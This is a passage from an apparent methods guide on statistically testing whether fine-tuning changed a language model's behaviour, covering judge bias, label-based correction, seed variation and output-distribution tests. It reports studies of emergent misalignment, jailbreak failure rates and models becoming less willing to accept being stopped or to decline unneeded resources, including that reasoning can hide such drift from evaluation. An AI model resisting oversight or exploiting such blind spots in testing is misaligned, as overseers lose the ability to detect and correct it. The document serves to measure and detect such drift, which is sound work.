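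Adding a second judge helps less than you might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined language-model judges' verdicts on 84 cases that one judging model had got wrong with high confidence. These judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they don't share a bias.

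### Do stable biases cancel?

Kaplan argues that a before-and-after comparison largely avoids the problem of an imperfect judge, because biases that are the same for both versions of the model cancel out. This fails if the judge can't detect any of the change in behaviour. On this view, the judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it scores. Arawjo, by contrast, warns researchers never to run tests on raw judge scores, however well the judge agrees with people.

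Both accept the algebra above. Arawjo's simulations include a judge that shifts every group's scores equally, and the preprint notes that such a shift cancels. They disagree on whether an evaluator can assume the judge makes the same errors on both checkpoints' responses.

Kaplan's main evidence is a null test, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. This shows that the judge's errors cancel when both sets of responses come from the same model, but they may not cancel after fine-tuning, which can change the style of the responses and the mix of easy and hard cases.

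The preprint also checks the judge against blind labels for 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all 60, and the author labelled 20 of them. The judge's verdicts matched these labels on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. Sixty replies are too few to compare the judge's error rates between checkpoints. Even with 30 replies from each of two checkpoints, the difference between two error rates of 4% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

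In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the same AI judges made different errors on different groups. The data were 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics ($p$ = 0.47). The average score from six judges, each from a different provider, gave $p$ = 0.0002, because the panel overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. The example shows that using the same judges for every group doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, but it doesn't show how often fine-tuning causes this problem, because the groups differed in topic rather than in training.

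For a judge's bias to fully explain the 43-point drop in Kaplan's largest result, the judge's signed error would have to differ by 43 points between the two checkpoints, which is hard to believe. The main comparisons are also between two models fine-tuned on answers to the same questions, which makes similar error rates more plausible. Smaller results are less secure. The judge assigned a category even to replies based on a misreading of the question, and three marginal results, including a 6-point effect, lost significance when Kaplan excluded those replies.

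In a given study, an evaluator can use human labels to test whether the judge's signed error differs between the two checkpoints. The evaluator draws random responses from both checkpoints, has people label them without knowing their source, and compares the judge's signed errors. With the error rates from the first example and the equivalence formula given earlier, the evaluator would need about 370 labels per checkpoint to show that the two signed errors differ by less than 5 points, and about 2,300 to show that they differ by less than 2 points. The evaluator can also use the labels to correct the comparison, which removes the need to assume that the errors are equal.

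### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often justify using raw judge scores by reporting high agreement with human raters. Arawjo simulated this practice by generating human scores with no true difference between groups, then adding various biases and amounts of noise to produce judge scores. The simulation tested those judge scores directly. For scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The false positive rate fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

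The reason is that a noisy judge can drown out its own bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that human scores have a standard deviation of 1, each checkpoint has 200 responses, and the judge overrates one checkpoint by 0.3:

| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Correlation with human scores | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |

The bias is the same in both rows, but the less noisy judge gives a smaller standard error, so the bias more often produces a significant result.

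In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but not to 5%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. At a kappa of 0.81, the false-positive rate was still about 37% under strong bias.

### Correcting the comparison with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a small number of human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge. For two checkpoints that answer the same prompts, it works as follows:

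1. The judge scores every response from both checkpoints.
2. The evaluator draws a random sample of the prompts, and people label both checkpoints' responses to them.
3. For each labelled prompt, the evaluator subtracts the human paired difference from the judge's paired difference. The average result estimates the judge's error in the comparison.
4. The evaluator subtracts this error from the change that the judge reported over all the prompts.
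5. The standard error includes both the uncertainty in the judge's average and the uncertainty in the correction.

The corrected estimate is

$$\hat d = \bar d^{\,\text{judge}}_{\text{all}} - \left(\bar d^{\,\text{judge}}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar d^{\,\text{human}}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corresponding estimate of a single rate is unbiased for any number of responses and labels. It also gives the variance, which makes it possible to see what the correction would do in the example where only the style changed. Suppose people label another 200 independent responses from each checkpoint, and the judge scores these too:

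| Method | Expected change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores alone | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 3.2 |
| The same with tuned weights | 0 | 2.3 |

The plain correction gives the judge's scores full weight, and this judge makes so many mistakes that the result is slightly less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge. Power tuning refines the correction by multiplying the judge's terms by a weight between 0 and 1, which the evaluator estimates from the labels. The best weights here are about 0.55 for the old checkpoint and 0.41 for the new one. Even unlimited judge scores would lower the standard error only to 2.2 points, so further precision requires more human labels.

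Evaluators can also estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels and solve the formula for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. For the new checkpoint, this gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10%, which is correct. An evaluator who had measured specificity only on the old checkpoint would instead calculate (0.18 − 0.05)/0.85 = 15.3%, because labels from one checkpoint cannot correct for errors that differ between the two.

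A joint test can use the same correction. Each labelled prompt then gives a vector of judge errors, one for each measure. If the labelled prompts are separate from the $n$ prompts that only the judge scores, the covariance matrix for the Wald statistic is

$$\hat V = \frac{S_{\text{judge}}}{n} + \frac{S_{\text{error}}}{m}$$

where $S_{\text{judge}}$ is the covariance matrix of the judge's paired differences, $S_{\text{error}}$ is that of its errors, and $m$ is the number of labelled prompts. People have to label every measure on those prompts, and $m$ must be much larger than the number of measures for the chi-square threshold to be reliable. Arawjo's evalstats package does not yet do this, and the preprint mentions analysis of several measures only as future work.

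### How many labels, and how good a judge?

Arawjo tested corrected versions of nine common tests in 2,046 simulated scenarios where there was no true difference, using 200 datasets per scenario and test. The scenarios varied the judge's bias and noise, the number of responses and the number of human labels. The uncorrected tests gave false positives 15% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the test, and the corrected ones 4% to 5%.

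On real judge scores, the uncorrected rates were far higher, between 57% and 97%, while the corrected rates stayed between 4% and 6%. The uncorrected rates overstate the risk in an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because Arawjo deliberately made the test difficult by using a different judge for each group.

The evalstats package reports corrected results only when each condition has at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Even 30 is very few for rare behaviours. A judge that errs on 5% of responses will make no errors in a sample of 30 about 21% of the time. The estimated correction is then zero, and the method treats the judge as perfect. Until evalstats handles this case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial labelled items to each condition, one false positive and one false negative.

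The value of the judge's scores depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between judge and human scores. With $m$ labelled items out of $N$ in total, the corrected analysis is about as precise as one using this many human labels:

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)}$$

With 30 labels, 300 items and $\rho^2$ = 0.4, the effective number of labels is about 47. Arawjo's simulations used 1,000 items, between 15 and 200 labels, and judges at six quality levels. At $\rho^2$ = 0.4, using the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average and by at least 1.36. At 0.2, the gain almost disappeared in the worst case. Arawjo therefore recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. For a paired test, the relevant correlation is between the judge's paired differences and the human raters'. This correlation can be lower than the one between their scores.

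The correction depends on choosing the responses that people label at random. If people label only the suspicious responses, the estimated error may not apply to the others. Adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at the labelled responses also invalidates the correction, because the judge will then make fewer errors on those responses than on the rest. Arawjo recommends using a separate set of labels to develop the judge.

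### Ordered scores

Many judges give a score, such as 1 to 5 for harmfulness, instead of a yes-or-no label. The ordinal (or cumulative) logistic model from the study of coding agents suits such scores, but it assumes that training multiplies the odds of exceeding each score by the same factor.

That assumption can fail badly. In this invented example, training makes responses more extreme in both directions:

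| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The odds of a score above 4 rise by a factor of 1.71, while the odds of a score above 1 fall to 0.58 of their former value. The model's single shift is zero because these changes balance, and the average score stays at 3. Neither analysis detects that the most harmful responses have become 1.5 times as common. An evaluator can check for this by estimating the change in odds separately at each cutpoint, or by planning a separate test for the highest score.

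The cumulative model also does not protect against judge bias. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the shift $\eta$ and the cutpoints $\theta_j$. If the judge scores the new checkpoint more strictly, all the cutpoints fall, which has exactly the same effect on the scores as a real increase in harmfulness. Only outside information, such as human labels, can distinguish the two.

### Floors and ceilings

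When nearly every response has the best or worst score, a test is less likely to detect a change. In Kaplan's study, a judge rated responses from 1 (misaligned) to 7 (aligned), and 97% of one fine-tuned model's responses received a 7. An improvement would hardly change the scores, and a response could become somewhat worse and still receive a 7.

The loss is easy to calculate if each response has an underlying quality that follows a normal distribution, and the judge gives the top score to any response above a cutoff. Suppose training lowers quality by 0.3 standard deviations, and each checkpoint gives 400 independent responses:

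| Top scores before | Top scores after | Expected z, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 3.4 |
| 97% | 94.3% | 1.9 |

The same change in quality would usually be significant in the first row but not in the second. Near the ceiling, the standard error in percentage points is smaller, but the change in the score shrinks even more. A test there can therefore have a low minimum detectable change in percentage points and still be insensitive to changes in underlying behaviour.

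The evaluator can address this problem by using harder prompts, on which the original checkpoint scores well away from both ends of the scale. The evaluator should choose these prompts in a pilot run and then draw new responses for the test, because reusing the pilot scores as the baseline would introduce regression to the mean. Human labels on the same scale do not solve the problem, because people would also give most of the responses to the current prompts the top score.

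## Does the result apply to the training method or only to one checkpoint?

Comparing two checkpoints tests a single training run. A claim about the training recipe needs replicate runs with different seeds, and a claim about the content of the data also needs a control fine-tune.

### Why more responses cannot replace more runs

In the first section's example, refusals fell by 5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9. Suppose the true change varies between runs of the recipe with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points. The evaluator has tested only one run, so the 5-point drop estimates the recipe's average effect with a standard error of √(1.9² + 3²) = 3.6 points. This lowers $z$ from 2.6 to 1.4 and raises the p-value from 0.009 to 0.16. With a hundred times as many prompts, the standard error would still be 3.0 points.

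With $R$ runs that all answer the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the average change is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the between-prompt variation that all the runs share, and $\sigma^2$ is the remaining variation between responses. Only more runs can shrink the first term. Five runs would reduce the standard error from 3.6 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on the extent to which the runs change the same prompts.

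An ordinary test leaves out $\tau$. If the recipe has no effect on average, such a test would still find a significant change in 29% of runs with 400 prompts and in 70% with 4,000. Most of these findings are correct for the checkpoint tested and are wrong only if taken as claims about the recipe's average effect.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much scores vary between fine-tuning runs by changing only the seed and using greedy decoding, so any spread in the scores had to come from training. The training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show.

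A significant result can disappear when someone repeats the training. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. With one seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the error rate by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0. With three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4% at every training-set size.

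The direction of a change can also depend on the seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined methods that train a model on its own answers. With the first seed, a method based on majority votes gained 20 of 175 problems and lost 11. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. The paper reports the three results separately because three seeds are too few to justify a pooled p-value.

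### How much safety behaviour varies between runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two datasets with five seeds each. The harmfulness score varied between seeds but rose well above the original model's in every case. They therefore have much stronger evidence that fine-tuning raised the score than for any single estimate of how much it rose. Smaller differences were less certain. The Llama models' average harmfulness was higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one run might have reached a different conclusion.

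Emergent misalignment also varies between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds for each. A judge scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. The paper counts a model as consistently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse with both seeds, which happened for two models. Three more showed a significant difference with one seed only. The table gives the difference for each seed, and the last column is a t-test that treats the two runs as the only two observations:

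| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant in the paper | p-value with runs as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only | 0.29 |

The p-values in the last column are high because two runs give little information about the spread, so they are not evidence that the effect is absent. A result that is significant with only one seed also doesn't show that misalignment appears in some runs and not in others, since all ten differences are positive and a noisy comparison can miss a real effect. An evaluator who wants to claim that two runs differ has to test the difference between them.

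Schreiber and Goldstein also measured truthfulness on a separate benchmark. Of the 15 combinations of model and seed that declined significantly on at least one measure, only five did so on both. Each replicate run therefore needs the full set of measures, because a change in one behaviour may not predict a change in another.

Random choices in pretraining also affect the original model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave each the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining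 run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the safety-training seed runs from 11% to 37%.

An evaluator who repeats only the safety training on one original model would miss the 32% of variance due to the pretraining run, which is more than 60% of the variance that the choice of data leaves unexplained. Their results could support a claim about fine-tuning that model, but not about the safety recipe in general. The pretraining run mattered even more for which prompts succeeded. Per-prompt failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, compared with 0.811 between models from two pretraining runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same in 67% of pairs of models with different safety-training seeds, and in 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

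Researchers do not always report how much results varied across repeated runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean across three seeds, which reduces noise but does not show whether the change occurred in every run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies cognitive biases, computes the standard deviation of the bias scores across three seeds and checks whether the combined result matches the biases of the original fine-tuned models.

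### What a control fine-tune adds

Replicate runs can show that a training method reliably changes behaviour, but not which part of the method is responsible. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the effect of the data's content is the difference in behaviour between the fine-tuned model and a control trained the same way on harmless data.

The control data should match the fine-tuning data in form as well as size, as secure code matches insecure code. Form matters because, as *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes, some reported misalignment may reflect surface properties of the training data. In that study, a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once. After the researchers normalised the data while keeping its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

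In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and benchmarked them on eight unwanted behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Twelve of the datasets have a control with the same prompts but aligned answers, and models fine-tuned on the controls barely changed. Each of the 104 fine-tunes is a single run, and the paper states that its intervals leave out variation between training seeds.

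Training randomness can still explain a difference between a fine-tune and its control when both use the same seed, although the paper also argues that it cannot. A shared seed gives both runs the same starting values and data order, but the two datasets then push the weights in different directions, and another seed could produce a different gap. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on other hardware. The new models' failure rates correlated with the original's barely more than they would have with a different seed. Fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining, so it may diverge less, but only replicate runs can establish that.

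The control needs replicate runs too. If both groups have $R$ runs and the same between-run standard deviation $\tau$, variation between runs adds $2\tau^2/R$ to the variance of the difference. With $\tau$ = 3 points, detecting a true 5-point difference with 80% power takes about seven runs in each group, even with unlimited prompts per run.

### Randomisation tests over runs

With so few runs, an evaluator can hardly check whether their results follow a normal distribution. A randomisation test avoids that assumption:

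1. List the planned runs, each with its own seed.
2. Randomly assign half of them to the data under study and half to the control data.
3. Train and score every run, and average each run's scores on each measure.
4. Compute the difference between the two groups.
5. Recompute it for every other way of dividing the runs into two groups of that size.
6. Take as the p-value the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large, in either direction.

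If the content makes no difference, each run would have produced the same scores with either dataset, so every division is equally likely. The most extreme result, in which every run in one group scores above every run in the other, has a mirror image with the groups exchanged. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of divisions:

| Runs per group | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
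|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per group, the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, no matter how large the effect is or how many prompts the evaluator uses.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) had three runs per group, and the groups' scores did not overlap on any of its four metrics. An exact rank test gave $p$ = 0.10 each time, while a t-test gave values between 0.003 and 0.008. The t-test can give smaller values because it assumes run scores are normally distributed and uses the distance between the groups as well as their order. Its results may well be right, but they depend on normality, which three runs per group are too few to check.

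*RealGuard* (2026) used t-tests to compare three runs of a new safety filter with a rival filter at each of three model sizes. All three p-values were 0.012 after Holm's correction. The tests treat the rival's published score as fixed, so they compare the new method with only one checkpoint of the rival method. If the rival's runs vary as much as the new method's, accounting for this variation halves each t-statistic and raises the corrected p-values to 0.048.

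An evaluator can also give each fine-tune and its control the same seed and flip the signs of the paired differences. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this and warns that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Pairing removes any variation that the shared seed causes in both runs, but it leaves fewer possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625, compared with 0.008 for five unpaired runs per group.

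A few runs also provide little evidence about rare training failures. If none of eight runs shows an outcome, the upper limit for its true frequency is still about 37%, according to the same paper.

### Testing several measures across runs

For a joint claim about a recipe, each run contributes one vector of average scores. Hotelling's test, which uses the correlations between measures, then has to estimate them from the runs. For two groups with $N$ runs in total, its statistic $T^2$ converts to

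$$F = \frac{N-K-1}{K(N-2)}\,T^2$$

with $K$ and $N-K-1$ degrees of freedom. Ten runs in two groups of five leave 8 degrees of freedom for the covariance matrix, so the matrix has no inverse once there are nine or more measures. The test becomes useless even before that:

| Measures | Smallest significant $T^2$ with 5 runs per group | With very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 19 | 7.8 |
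| 5 | 63 | 11.1 |
| 8 | about 15,000 | 15.5 |
| 9 or more | cannot be computed | 16.9 for 9 |

The remedies for too many measures are again to group them in advance or to use a sum of squares that needs no inverse matrix. The p-value for the sum of squares comes from recomputing it for each of the 252 divisions of the runs, keeping all of a run's measures together.

A mixed-effects model can use the individual responses and still treat the run as the unit of evidence. Let $c_j$ be ½ if run $j$ used the data under study and −½ if it was a control. The score of its response to prompt $i$ on measure $k$ is

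$$y_{kij} = \alpha_k + \beta_k c_j + r_{kj} + a_{ki} + b_{ki}\,c_j + \varepsilon_{kij}$$

The random effect $r_{kj}$ is the amount by which a run scores above or below the average for its group. The terms $a_{ki}$ and $b_{ki}$ let the baseline and the effect of the content vary by prompt, and $\varepsilon_{kij}$ is the remaining noise. As in the earlier mixed-effects model, the reduced model leaves out only the $\beta_k c_j$ terms. Without $r_{kj}$, the model would treat a thousand responses from one run as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the recipe. If each run has several responses per prompt, the model also needs a random effect for each combination of prompt and run.

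*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends this combination of mixed-effects models and likelihood-ratio tests for conclusions that extend beyond particular trained models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies the same principle to checkpoints saved during training, treating those from the same run as repeated measurements of that run. It uses either a random intercept for each run or standard errors clustered by run.

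The chi-square threshold is too low for so few runs. With five runs per group and enough prompts that only the variation between runs matters, a likelihood-ratio test at the 0.05 level gives false positives about 9% of the time for one measure and 17% for three. Simulating from the reduced model or using the F conversion is more accurate.

### Kaplan's experiment with known doses of harmful data

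The preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) uses a control fine-tune, several measures and some replicate runs. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions. In the control, every answer was correct. In the other fine-tunes, Kaplan replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. All the fine-tunes therefore had the same amount of training and differed only in the share of harmful answers.

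Kaplan measured three behaviours. Self-interest questions test whether the model turns down resources or access its task does not need, and oversight questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both sets have 30 questions with six paraphrases. The third set has 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Every model answered everything twice, and the confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions.

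Kaplan's null test, described in the previous section, gave no more false positives than expected: 2 in 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 in 40 on oversight and none in 40 on harmful requests. The test accounts for variation between responses but not between training runs.

The smallest change the design would usually detect depended on the measure and the model. It was about 3 points for self-interest in Qwen when it reasoned before answering, because nearly all its answers were aligned and so varied little. It was 8 points for one comparison with reasoning off, about 11 for Llama, and up to 23 for harmful requests.

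Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest moved from that of the correct-advice control, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
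| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data was indistinguishable from the control, and the 90% interval for the difference lay within 3 percentage points of zero. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the control. On medical questions that were not in the training data, this model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

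With reasoning off, training on correct advice alone (the control) lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points and Llama's by 19. Without this control, someone comparing the fine-tuned models only with the originals would have attributed those drops to the harmful content. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and labels them exploratory.

### Reasoning as a test condition

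A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In another experiment, Kaplan capped the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens. At 75% harmful data, the shift in self-interest was −20.9 points with no reasoning and −4.7 with at most 256 tokens. In a separate run, the shift was −22.9 with no reasoning and −14.9 when 256 tokens of repeated dots replaced the reasoning, but the evidence that the dots reduced the shift at all is weak.

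Kaplan suggests three explanations, which may all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Finally, reasoning brings every version of the model close to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences between versions, although this ceiling cannot account for most of a 30-point gap.

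A joint test of Qwen with reasoning on would not have detected the change at 75%, no matter how many prompts it used. Evaluators should therefore treat each behaviour as two separate measures, one with reasoning on and one with reasoning off. The two measures come from the same weights and often the same prompts, so a joint test has to account for their correlation.

### How far Kaplan's results generalise

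Most doses have a single training run. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a second seed:

| Fine-tune | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75% harmful, reasoning on | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen, 100% harmful, reasoning on | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| Llama, 100% harmful | −30.6 | −25.3 |

The pairs agree within their confidence intervals, but all the figures for a given model use the same control run. If that run happened to be unusually well aligned, all the measured shifts would be too large, and repeating the harmful fine-tunes with a second seed would not reveal the error.

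The six fine-tunes give some evidence that the result applies to the training method, not only to one checkpoint. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers fell at every step as the harmful share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%. If the harmful share made no difference and all orders were equally likely, a perfect rise or fall would occur in 2 of the 720 possible orders, so $p$ = 0.003. This is only approximate evidence about the training method, because the six runs used the same training seed and overlapping data.

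In Kaplan's measurements of the models' internal activity, two fine-tunes with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full effect on some traits, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%. Error bars based on the prompts alone would be far too narrow for a claim about the training method, because they leave out the variation between training runs.

Readings of the unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The reasoning-on series compares fine-tunes measured on different instances, so shifts of 1 or 2 points in that series are uninformative. The reasoning-off and Llama comparisons do not have this problem. Both models are small, and it is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger ones.

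Kaplan tested each behaviour separately and ran no joint test. The published figures are enough for a rough one for Qwen at 25% harmful data with reasoning off, where self-interest fell by 4.7 points (standard error about 2.9) and oversight by 1.7 (about 3.1). The two measures use separate sets of questions. Their squared z-values add up to 3.0 on 2 degrees of freedom, which gives $p$ = 0.22, so the two measures together give no good evidence of a change at that dose.

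An overall score can miss a large change in one dimension. In an earlier trial with 47 questions across seven dimensions, training on entirely harmful data changed the combined score by −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to 2.4), but self-interest fell by about 18 points (interval roughly 7 to 30). That drop has a p-value of about 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction for the seven dimensions, although it rests on very few questions. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, where the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because Kaplan had chosen the dimension for its large effect.

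## Can a test compare whole outputs or monitor a model continuously?

Every test so far uses measures that someone chose, so it can miss a change that none of them covers. A two-sample test on text compares the responses themselves. The tests so far also assume that the evaluator collects all the data before testing once, but someone monitoring a model may want to check the results every day, which sequential tests allow.

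### The distance between two sets of responses

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply one to text using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on comparing responses in pairs. A function called a kernel, $k(y, y')$, measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are. If $P$ is the distribution of the original model's responses and $Q$ that of the other model's,

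$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\,y' \sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each model's responses, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two models' responses. If the distributions are identical, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. It is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ. In an invented example, each word is one token:

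| Checkpoint | One response | Another response |
|---|---|---|
| Before | I cannot help you | I cannot assist you |
| After | I will not help | I will not assist |

Two responses from the same checkpoint match at three positions, while responses from different checkpoints match only at the opening "I". The estimated MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4, a large distance even though all four responses are refusals.

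The evaluator can get the p-value from a permutation test like the earlier one on training runs, but redividing the pooled responses and recomputing the MMD each time. With these four responses, two of the six possible divisions give an MMD of 4 and the rest give less, so $p$ = 1/3. Four responses are too few for a useful test. In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 responses per prompt, and cut each response off at 50 tokens. Their median power was 77% for detecting watermarked output or weights stored with less numerical precision.

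The Hamming kernel can miss real changes, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the original model answers "Yes, safe" half of the time and "No, unsafe" otherwise, and the new model answers "Yes, unsafe" or "No, safe" equally often. Each word is still as common at each position, so the MMD is zero. The kernel can also exaggerate trivial changes. An extra word at the start of a response moves every later word by one position, which removes most of the matches.

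### Why "no change at all" is usually false after fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code, then had both versions continue Wikipedia passages. The test had more than 50% power in both cases after one pass through the data, which took 42 training steps. The model trained on code had therefore changed detectably on text unrelated to its training.

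This result makes the test less useful to a developer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and almost any change to the weights alters the probability of almost every token at least slightly. The null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical is therefore false, and with enough responses the test will reject it, whether the fine-tune removed the model's refusals or made it use more commas.

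The size of the MMD only roughly indicates how important a difference is. Across pairs of models and services, it explained 39% of the variance in the difference in accuracy on programming problems. In several cases the MMD was large but the difference in accuracy was small, often because both models failed nearly every problem with different wrong answers.

The test is more useful to customers who cannot see the weights, because for them the hypothesis of no change may well be true. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and flagged 11. They flagged a service only if its output differed from the published model's at both of two common levels of numerical precision.

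Later methods detect even smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the fact that some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They send the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly, average the logarithm of each token's probability, and run a permutation test on the differences between two periods. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning. They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models, using AUC, here the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one:

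| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD on 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

These results come from ten responses per prompt, and the MMD test would perform better with more. All three methods had difficulty with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. For the same number of steps, LoRA changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning.

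When a service does not report probabilities, an auditor can use prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds these "border inputs" by sending each of many random prompts three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different tokens. A tiny change to the weights can break such a tie, so that the prompt starts to give only one answer. The method performed about as well as those that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that use only text. But because the prompts are chosen for their sensitivity, a large difference on them does not indicate how much the model changed on ordinary prompts.

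A detected change may not involve the weights, since the hardware and software that run a model also affect its output. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services for over four months using log probabilities and found 37 suspected changes. They could not determine the causes, and none of the four providers they are known to have contacted explained any of the changes.

### Comparing responses by meaning

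A test can ignore differences in wording by comparing meanings instead of tokens. Rauba and colleagues developed a test of this kind for any intervention on a model or its prompt. To compare two checkpoints on one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw $k$ responses from each checkpoint.
2. Use an embedding model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original responses. Call this set of similarities $P_0$.
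4. Compute the similarity of every original response to every new one. Call this set $P_1$.
5. Measure how far $P_0$ and $P_1$ differ.
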